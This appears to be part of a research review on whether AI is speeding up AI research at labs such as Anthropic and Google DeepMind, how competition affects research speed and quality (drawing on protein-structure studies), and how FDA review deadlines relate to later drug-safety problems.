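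Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in its code output in 2026. A July note from METR (2026), a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes two scenarios consistent with this increase. In one, code is a poor substitute for other research work, so researchers would have put most of the time they saved into other things, and coding must have become at least 23 times as fast. In the other, coding has sped up much less, but extra code is valuable enough that researchers choose to write a lot more of it. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, presents its assumptions and conclusion as a personal opinion with which others at METR disagree.

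### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on compute, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

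The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Such an acceleration is surprising if the formula above is roughly right. Suppose better algorithms accounted for half of the earlier progress and growing compute for the other half. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. With a λ of 0.5, this takes nine times the research effort, and more if ideas are getting harder to find. METR similarly argues that diminishing returns and the need for compute would make a marked acceleration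 unlikely without a remarkable increase in other inputs. Either AI has provided such an increase, the penalties are milder than economists tend to assume, or the index exaggerates the change.

The index may be unreliable. It concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on those tasks. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

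A change of technique can also speed up progress without an increase in research labour. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was two to three times as fast among these models as among others.

The assessment could also have understated the speed-up. METR notes that some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and that the index has sometimes understated gains in real use. Employees' estimates were far higher. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal polls in which staff put the speed-up from the latest model at up to 12 times. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does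 not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material. It warns that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. They found no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would block further progress over the next 12 months, but had changed their minds about this several times.

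Anthropic's published estimate was lower. In a report released in August, it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

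On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds little to METR's evidence about how much AI had already sped up the work.

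### Google DeepMind's two accounts

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report for a new model, reached a different conclusion about the company's own research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the company surveyed 12 senior staff and found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. The article also reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

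Google DeepMind also tracks its models on an index built from 92 tests. From April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. The difference is not statistically significant, so it could be chance or a real acceleration. If it is real, the increase of about 30% would match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The two companies' results may therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest, although they use different indexes and Google DeepMind had only about six months of recent data. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

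Six weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November.

The company may have learned something new in those weeks, but the two accounts also concern different things. AI could help engineers tune and release several variants of a model quickly without speeding up the underlying research. An interview is also a chance to promote a product, while a finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report would raise awkward questions about risk. The October report is better evidence because it gives figures, although a survey of 12 people is weak evidence about a whole laboratory.

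### Predicting what a budget will buy

Experts underestimated the recent acceleration. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The effect of a larger budget is easier to predict when researchers and compute grow together. If a company doubles both its researchers and its research compute, and prices stay the same, its research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Algorithms should then improve about 23% faster if λ is 0.3, 41% faster if it is 0.5 and 62% faster if it is 0.7. This range is wide, but narrow enough to be useful for planning.

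If the company also doubles the size of its largest training run, each near-frontier experiment needs twice as much compute, so the company can run no more of them than before. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, its algorithms then improve no faster, despite the doubled spending. The larger run should still produce a better model, so extra spending can speed up progress in models without speeding up research. Google DeepMind, for example, credits compute for part of Argon's score.

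The effect of a budget spent mainly on AI labour is the hardest to predict. As the earlier table shows, a hundredfold increase in labour could raise the pace of research by 4% or make it six times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most, including how quickly algorithms improve inside each company, how each company divides its research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies have a competitive reason to keep these figures secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster.

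## Does competition speed up research, and does quality suffer?

Budgets, staff and chips determine what a developer can do, and its rivals may affect how it uses them. Competition usually brings the first result sooner, partly because rivals can spur each other on and partly because more teams are trying. In structural biology, the field with the best evidence, competition also seems to lower the quality of the most important work. Later researchers fix most of the resulting flaws, but this is slow and expensive.

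### More teams, more chances

Economists often study rivalry in research with patent race models, in which only the first firm to make a discovery wins the prize. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979), an influential example, assumes that each firm succeeds at a random moment, at a rate that depends on how much it has invested. A firm with a rate of 0.1 a year takes ten years on average. If firms work independently, their rates add up, so when *n* firms each have a rate of *h*, the average wait for the first success is 1/(*n* × *h*) years.

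If five teams each have a rate of 0.1 per year, their combined rate is 0.5, so the first success comes after two years on average. The chance of success within a year is about 10% with one team and 39% with five. No individual team is faster, however, and each would still take ten years on average on its own.

This entry effect depends on chance differences in how long teams take. If every team needed exactly ten years, five teams would take as long as one. If each team took between eight and twelve years, with all durations equally likely, the first of five would finish after about eight years and eight months on average. Adding teams therefore saves the most time when the time to success is least predictable.

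In principle, competing teams can finish sooner without doing more work in total. Five teams working for two years do ten team-years of work, the same as one team working for ten. For this to hold, the losers have to stop as soon as one team wins, and a team's chance of success has to stay the same however long it has been working. Loury's model assumes this constant chance, but real teams usually make progress that their rivals have to duplicate. The teams also have to be independent, which Scherer warned is less likely when they belong to the same organisation.

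### Do rivals make each other work harder?

In Loury's model, each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, because it pays the whole cost of its research at the start and is less likely to get the money back. The extra firms more than make up for this, so the first discovery still comes sooner. In the example above, if competition cut each team's rate from 0.1 to 0.08, the average wait would be two and a half years instead of two, which is still much less than the ten years for a single team.

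*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption and got the opposite result. In its model, a firm pays most of its costs as it goes along and stops when any firm succeeds. A firm with more rivals expects the race to end sooner, so it can afford to spend faster, and each firm works harder as the field grows. If the extra effort raised each team's rate to 0.12, the average wait would fall to about 20 months.

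Which version fits AI better depends on the type of spending. A company that has committed to years of payments for chips resembles Loury's firms, although it can use the chips for something else if it loses. A company that rents chips by the hour for a single project is closer to Lee and Wilde's firms.

Competition can also speed up research too much. Loury found that each firm invests more than is best for society, because part of its gain from winning is a rival's loss. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also concluded that competition in research raises innovation, possibly beyond the best level for society, and that firms may do their research too quickly and take too few risks.

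### Why competition can discourage firms that are behind

In these models all firms start in the same position, but in real industries some are ahead of others. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and innovation*, argue that competition encourages firms that are neck and neck to innovate but discourages those that have fallen behind.

The table gives invented yearly profits for an industry with two firms.

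| | Each firm, when level | Leader | Laggard | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Strong competition | 10 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 10 |

When firms are evenly matched, strong competition drives down prices, so each firm has more to gain from pulling ahead. A laggard has little to gain from catching up, since it would then face the same low prices.

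The overall effect depends on how many industries are level. When competition is weak, most industries are level, because laggards catch up readily and level firms have little reason to pull ahead. In that case, more competition increases innovation. When competition is already strong, most industries have a clear leader, because level firms soon pull ahead and laggards seldom catch up, so more competition reduces innovation. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, following an inverted U.

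Aghion and colleagues found strong evidence of this curve in data on British firms' patents at the US patent office, which an earlier version of the paper describes (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002). The data also supported two more of the model's predictions: the gap between leaders and followers widened with competition, and the curve was steeper in industries where this gap was smaller. These results make the explanation more believable than the curve alone would, since many theories could produce a hump.

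The inverted U may not hold everywhere. In 2013 the economist Aamir Hashmi repeated the test with American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, perhaps because those firms were further apart technologically. Counting patents per firm can also mislead about how fast an industry is progressing. An article from the Mises Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes a model by the economist Bento in which competition makes each firm put less into innovation, but the industry still progresses faster because it has more firms.

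Some followers may give up altogether. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a paper by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, describes a race in which experience raises a firm's chance of making the discovery. If both firms would lose money by racing to the end, even a tiny head start makes the follower drop out, and the leader can then proceed as if it had no rival. But in simulations Ulrich Doraszelski published in 2003, a leader sometimes relaxed because its accumulated knowledge was likely to produce the discovery anyway, and the follower worked harder to catch up. A close race therefore doesn't always produce the greatest effort.

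### Stopping early for fear of losing

A discovery in a patent race is either made or not made, so these models cannot show whether competition leads to worse work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, study this with a model of a priority race, a contest in which several teams work on the same problem and most of the credit goes to the first to publish. Two scientists may be working on the same project, and each decides how long to spend on it before publishing. A scientist who spends *m* months on a project can expect this reward:

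e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [π × θ₁ + (1 − π) × θ₂]

*P* is the project's potential, meaning how important a perfect result would be, and *Q*(*m*) is the share of that potential the scientist achieves. *Q* rises with time, but more slowly each month. The first term makes later rewards worth less. The bracket is the expected share of the credit, where π is the chance of finishing first, θ₁ is the winner's share and θ₂ is the loser's.

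Another month of work raises *Q* but lowers π. Scientists don't know whether they have a rival or how far along that rival is, so they can't tell when they are ahead and could slow down. They stop sooner if a rival is more likely, if rivals tend to start at about the same time, or if the winner gets much more credit than the loser.

A project's potential multiplies the whole reward, so it gives a scientist no direct reason to hurry. But important projects attract more rivals, which makes everyone working on them stop sooner. The model therefore implies, perversely, that scientists will do their worst work on the most important problems.

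### Measuring quality in the Protein Data Bank

Testing this requires a measure of how well scientists did the work, separate from how important the work was. Citations reflect both, but structural biology has a better measure. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the study period.

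Most of them use X-ray crystallography. A scientist first grows crystals of the protein, which takes much trial and error, then fires X-rays at them and records the pattern of spots. The scientist then builds a model of the atoms and adjusts it until it fits the pattern. Extra time can produce better crystals and a better fit.

Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality into one index:

- resolution, the finest detail that the X-ray data can show
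- R-free, which measures how badly the model fits data that the scientist set aside and did not use to build it
- the share of the protein's building blocks that the model places at implausible angles

The archive calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot inflate their scores. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by using facts known beforehand, such as its type, its species of origin and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would get. They measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the slowest step, so the evidence is weaker on speed than on quality.

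The sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. Hill and Stein compared structures with high potential (the 90th percentile) to those with low potential (the 10th), leaving out a group of publicly funded projects discussed below. High-potential structures were 60% more likely to be in a priority race, though the chance was still only about 10%. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months (11%) faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average high-potential structure was worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

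The gap in quality remained at about half a standard deviation when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, which suggests that it does not arise simply because careless scientists are drawn to famous problems. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison. The gap in quality also appeared among papers in the same journal, so differing editorial standards do not explain it.

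### Are important proteins just harder?

If important proteins are also harder to solve, their published structures could be worse even if nobody rushed. Hill and Stein first adjusted for three measures of a protein's size, since large proteins are harder to crystallise and model. Potential and the year of deposit alone explained 7% of the variation in quality, and adding size raised this to 21%. But adjusting for size reduced the effect of potential by only about 10%, so size explains little of the gap. A protein can still be difficult for other reasons, since a single amino acid can determine whether it forms usable crystals.

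Their second test used structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of protein structures and share them with everyone. Only 19% of the structures these groups deposit lead to a publication, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have much less reason to fear that a rival will publish first. If important proteins were simply harder to solve, these groups should do worse on them too.

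The quality of their work also fell, but by much less. It dropped by about 0.26 standard deviations between low-potential and high-potential structures, compared with about 0.65 for other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. This is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a similar unexposed group. The same comparison suggests that competition makes scientists finish important structures more than four months sooner.

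Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate, because structural-genomics researchers may care a little about priority. But the figure could be too high, because it depends on hidden difficulty affecting both groups equally. Structural-genomics groups can choose among many proteins. If they more readily abandon an important protein that crystallises badly, the ones they deposit will be unusually easy, and other scientists will look worse by comparison.

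These groups also finished their structures over a year sooner on average, and their work was at least as good. Much of the time saved probably came from not writing papers. A short project is therefore not necessarily careless, since the effect on quality depends on which step the team skips.

The most direct comparison gives the theory less support. Structures that turned out to be in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than other structures, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, while the data show only races in which both teams got close to publishing. Many scientists who feared a rival never had one, which would hide much of the effect.

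Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because they matter for medicine, but they are no larger or more complex on average. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the analysis implies that scientists finished work on them about two months sooner, with quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports the theory that competition speeds up research and lowers its quality only if human proteins are not harder to work on in ways the complexity measures miss.

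No single test is conclusive, but difficulty would have to work in quite a complicated way to explain all of these results. Competition probably causes a large part of the gap, perhaps more than half.

### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of project difficulty. They asked 309 structural biologists about imaginary projects and varied the details at random. Those who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of facing a rival team at 72% on average, compared with 57% for those who expected a middling one.

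In another question, some scientists were told that a rival was unlikely (less than a 10% chance) and others that one was likely (more than 90%). Those told a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Their score on an index of how many checks they would carry out, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, was only 3.4% lower. The most substantial checks, repeating the main experiment and running additional ones, fell by 5% to 10%.

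The expected time fell by about a third, while the checks fell only slightly. Some scientists may have planned to work longer hours or put other projects aside, which wouldn't necessarily make the work worse. But they may also have been reluctant to admit that they would cut corners. The index also counts a check as done even if it is done quickly, so it could miss much of the loss in quality.

More than 8,000 researchers in fields from ecology to optics answered the same questions. In every field, they said they would finish sooner if a rival was likely, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. The tendency to rush therefore seems common in science, although fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part. Structural biology was unusual only in that a project's importance raised the expected competition more than in other fields, so important work in those fields may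 suffer less compared with ordinary work.

In a 2019 laboratory game run by Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex, people who competed to be first gathered less information before answering. Chance decided who competed, so hard problems cannot explain the result. The game gives some evidence of how people behave when they compete, but it was short and left out the careers and reputations that real scientists have at stake. Tiokhin and colleagues later set out a related idea in a model where scientists choose how large a sample to collect. Because larger samples take longer, competition in the model leads to smaller ones. Halving the sample of a study that had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect reduces that chance to about 51%.

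### How much does the loser lose?

How much scientists rush should depend on how much they expect to lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss in 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, teams had independently deposited the same protein before either result became public. Because deposits stay secret until publication, the losers had usually finished their work before they learned of the winner.

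In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of a pair of linked proteins on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one a week later. The Californian team published first, in *Science*, and its paper received 52 citations in five years. The Dutch paper appeared in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

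On average, losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. They were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Credit was far from winner-take-all, but losing also affected careers. Scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and 34% fewer if they were new to the field.

The winners may already have been better scientists, since more of them came from leading universities. Hill and Stein adjusted for many such differences, and the winners' and losers' structures were almost equally good. The similar quality also fits their model, because both teams in a race have a reason to rush.

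Scientists overestimate the stakes of being beaten to publication. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. They expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations. Beliefs like these could make scientists rush far more than the real rewards justify.

An invented example shows how much the split of credit matters in the model. Suppose quality after *m* months is *m*/(*m* + 6), so a scientist achieves half of a project's potential after six months and two-thirds after twelve. Each month of delay makes the reward worth 1% less. In the case with competition, there is certain to be a second scientist, who started up to a year before or after the first. Each scientist makes the best choice given what the other does.

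| Situation | Time spent | Quality achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 22 months | 78% |
| Loser gets 21% less than the winner (the measured gap) | 15 months | 71% |
| Loser gets 59% less (the gap scientists expect) | 9 months | 60% |
| Loser gets nothing | 6 months | 48% |

The mistaken belief alone shortens the project by another six months and lowers its quality by 11 points. Correcting the belief could therefore reduce rushing without changing the rewards. Giving the loser more credit, as some journals now try to do, could also reduce rushing.

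### Repairing the damage

Poor first attempts would matter less if other scientists could easily improve them. Hill and Stein mention an ornithologist who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If competition from a rival had led him to publish with only half the species, someone could have added the rest later without repeating his work.

Protein structures are different because improving one usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. In another of their examples, a scientist can produce a good structure in a year or a rough one in six months. If the scientist rushes, somebody else then needs a full year to produce a good structure, so the field spends 18 months on work that could have taken 12.

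Designing a drug around a protein generally requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 35% of the original structures from ordinary laboratories did not meet this threshold. Based on the comparison with structural-genomics groups, later work is estimated to recover about 75% of the quality lost to racing. But when a structure is improved, the first improvement comes after 3.1 years on average and the best version after 4.1 years. Competition may therefore produce a rough structure a few months sooner but delay a good one by years.

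Hill and Stein estimate the cost of the repeated work by multiplying the number of repeat structures by $120,000, the approximate cost of solving one. This gives a total of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion with other assumptions about the cost per structure. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

The lower figures are more believable because the highest ones count nearly 55,000 repeat structures, of which only about 20,000 improved on the original and came from outside the original race. Some of those improvements would probably have happened anyway as equipment got better. But the estimate leaves out the cost of delays to drug development. Hill and Stein do not claim that science would be better off with less competition overall, since competition may also encourage effort and attract talented people.

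Structural biologists once avoided this problem through an informal custom. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it work out the structure without competition. This arrangement is ideal in Hill and Stein's model, because several teams help while success is uncertain, as it is when growing crystals. Once one team has succeeded, the rest is mostly steady work, and a second team adds pressure but little chance of success. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

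### How similar is AI research?

Hill and Stein name three conditions that would make another field behave like structural biology: researchers agree beforehand on which projects are valuable, coming second is a serious disadvantage, and extra time reliably improves the work. The third condition may not hold if quality depends on sudden breakthroughs.

AI development meets the first condition fairly well. The leading companies build similar general-purpose models, compare them on many of the same tests and compete for many of the same customers. Agreement is weaker in exploratory research, where nobody knows which new method will matter.

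The second condition is harder to judge because AI companies are not competing to reach a single endpoint. A company whose model comes out second can still sell it and may take the lead with its next release a few weeks later, so the penalty for losing any one round seems modest. But managers may overestimate the penalty, as biologists do, or believe that an early lead will become permanent. Some formal models of AI races even assume that losing could be disastrous.

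Whether AI meets the third condition depends on the stage of the work. More time tends to improve the results of cleaning data, testing a model and correcting its behaviour, so stopping early should leave more defects. Finding a better algorithm is more like the random discovery in Loury's model, and several independent companies may find one much sooner than a single company would. But the entry effect could be small if the companies all pursue similar ideas. They also compete for the same chips and researchers, so a new company may slow the existing ones.

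AI companies know more about their rivals than structural biologists do about theirs. A biologist may learn of a competitor only when the competitor publishes, whereas an AI company can test a rival's latest model on the day it comes out. The company can then take more time if it is far ahead, or may hurry if the two are level. Theoretical models with leaders and laggards are therefore more relevant to AI than a model in which nobody knows who is ahead.

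The two fields also differ in how hard mistakes are to fix. An AI developer can often correct a released model with more training or an extra filter, whereas a crystallographer must start again. A flaw that dates from pre-training may be much harder to remove. A faulty AI model can also harm its users before anyone repairs it, while a poor protein structure mostly wastes other researchers' time.

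Finally, every structure in the Protein Data Bank comes with quality scores that the researchers who submitted it cannot manipulate. A drug company can check these scores before relying on the structure. AI has many capability tests but no equally objective measure of how carefully a company built its model, so customers would find it harder to notice if competition made the work worse.

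## When do deadlines and time pressure cause more errors?

Unlike structural biologists, who hurry because they fear a rival, drug regulators often face deadlines but no competition. Their decisions can therefore show how time pressure affects safety when there is no race. Regulators publish the date of each approval, and doctors, patients and manufacturers later report harm, so researchers can compare the two. The evidence suggests that rushed approvals are less safe, though probably by less than the first study of the subject implied.

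### How deadlines changed American drug reviews

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works, in an application that can run to 100,000 pages. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) point out in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that reviewers not only accept or reject the application but also decide the dose, the diseases the drug may treat and the warnings on its label. A reviewer in a hurry could approve a good drug at an unsafe dose, or fail to require a warning about a dangerous interaction with another medicine.

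The FDA had no time limit for these reviews until 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. It then had to decide nine in ten applications within six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and within twelve months for the rest. The twelve-month limit fell to ten months in 1997. If the FDA was late too often, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

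*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, uses data on 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to study how reviewers responded to the deadlines. For each month of a review, the paper estimates how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Under the new rules, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely in the sixth as in the eighth. Approvals stayed common in the seventh and ninth months. But the deadlines clearly changed when reviewers made their decisions, because there had been no peak at six months before the law, and the peak for standard drugs also moved when Congress shortened their limit from twelve months to ten.

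### Did the deadlines make approvals less safe?

*Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons, with an odds ratio of 5.5. Because withdrawals are rare, this means the risk was roughly five times as high. But the estimate is imprecise because there were so few withdrawals. The confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been small or very large.

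The FDA objected that Carpenter's data contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug label, but replied that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The original figures showed serious safety problems, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, in 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226.

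The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. The new percentages mean that about 13 drugs approved near the deadline had problems, compared with 11 approved at other times. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline would have had problems, so the finding depends on about nine extra drugs. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but four or five missing warnings matter a good deal when the total is so small.

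Carpenter and colleagues later repeated the analysis with 337 drugs. The odds ratio for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline was 3.27 for a new boxed warning and 6.92 for a withdrawal. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA. They also compared these drugs with ones that had taken equally long to review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. Hard cases take longer to review, so without this comparison, the drugs approved late might simply have been the more dangerous ones.

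Researchers including Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered Carpenter in 2008, reached the opposite conclusion. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs that companies submitted from late 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. Eleven of these drugs later left the market for safety reasons, and 30 received new boxed warnings. Neither clinical trial size nor approval timing predicted which ones. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the timing measures included how close to its target date the FDA approved each drug.

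Carpenter had a published finding to defend, and the FDA had its reputation. Schick and colleagues probably had more accurate records, but with about 40 serious events among 219 drugs, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also left out biologics (drugs made from living cells) and the first five years of the deadlines.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017; abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*) followed 222 new drugs and biologics for a median of almost 12 years. They counted the FDA's public safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals, which gave 123 events. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many events as others (interval 1.19 to 3.05). Many of the same drugs appear in all these studies, so Downing's result is not fully independent of Carpenter's. Still, a rate somewhat less than double seems the most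 believable estimate, because this study counted the most events and its researchers had no part in the original dispute.

### Fast reviews and rushed reviews

Downing and colleagues also found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. According to The Medicine Maker's *A Positive Sum Game*, their explanation is that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety, so reviewers can finish them early without skipping anything.

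The length of a review is a poor measure of haste, and studies that rely on it disagree. Pinnow (2016), in *Correlates of Labeling Changes and Serious Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entities*, followed 278 drugs and found that each ten-day reduction in approval time was associated with a 3% higher risk of later safety changes, or about 9% for a month, but only for priority drugs. These drugs often treat patients who have few alternatives, so a regulator may sensibly accept more risk regardless of how quickly it reviews them.

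It is also hard to tell whether time pressure causes errors in the FDA's expedited programmes for urgently needed drugs. In *Expedited approval programs and potential impact on drug postmarketing safety-related actions*, Moureaud, Kidd and Jones, who work at the FDA, reviewed five studies, all of which linked these programmes to more frequent, earlier or more serious label changes. In one study, expedited drugs averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes per year, compared with 0.68 for other drugs. The reviewers say these findings cannot prove that the programmes caused the changes. One programme lets a company show that a drug improves a laboratory measure instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. FDA staff then have less evidence as well as less time, and the lack of evidence alone could explain the later label changes.

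*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Nardinelli also co-wrote this paper. If deadlines do harm, one might expect drugs in general to have become less safe, but the law brought money as well as deadlines. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and by 2008 company fees paid for about half of what the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. More reviewers could have improved most decisions while deadlines made a few worse, leaving the average about the same.

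### The December surge

Cohen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying deadlines that were not set by law. Official targets run from the day a company applies, so they fall throughout the year, but regulators seem to like finishing pending work before the year ends. The sample covers 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 approvals up to 2014 in the European Union (EU), several of its member states, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea.

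December accounted for 15% of drug approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The American figure is probably more reliable because it uses the FDA's own dates, while the other comes from a commercial database that lists when a drug was first registered or launched. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month. American regulators approved about 45% more drugs in the last ten days of the month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

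The timing of drug approvals varied with local holidays. Approvals rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving but not in other countries, and they rose in China, Japan and South Korea in the week before Lunar New Year but not in America or Europe. An official quota is unlikely to explain the FDA's December surge, because the agency reports its output for a financial year that ends in September.

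Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The increase was about 23% in the United States (95% interval roughly 0% to 50%) and 18% in the EU (6% to 32%), so the American estimate is imprecise. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the increase was about 24% in the United States but only 8% in the EU. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more adverse effects in the United States but not in Europe, which is consistent with the holiday rush causing the increase.

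Cohen and colleagues tested whether regulators leave their most difficult cases until the end of the year, which could explain the effect. The effect remained after they adjusted for the disease, the size of the market and priority status. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others, whether novelty meant an unusual molecule or a new biological target.

Companies might instead time their applications so that decisions fall when reviewers are busiest. With review targets of ten months for standard drugs and six for priority ones, a company that wanted a December decision would apply in February or June, respectively. Cohen and colleagues used the application dates of American drugs to work out when each decision was due. Drugs with a decision due in December had no more adverse effects than others, and if anything slightly fewer. Drugs that regulators approved in December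 did have more adverse effects, regardless of when the decision was due.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of harm. It relies on adverse-effect reports from manufacturers, doctors and patients, who leave out many cases and misremember others. A report shows only that someone suspected the drug of causing harm. Widely used drugs also get more reports, so a safe drug that many people take can look worse than a dangerous one that few doctors prescribe. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for how widely Americans used each drug and found the same pattern, including for hospitalisations and deaths. They had no adverse-effect data from Asia, so they could not test whether the Lunar New Year rush did any harm there.

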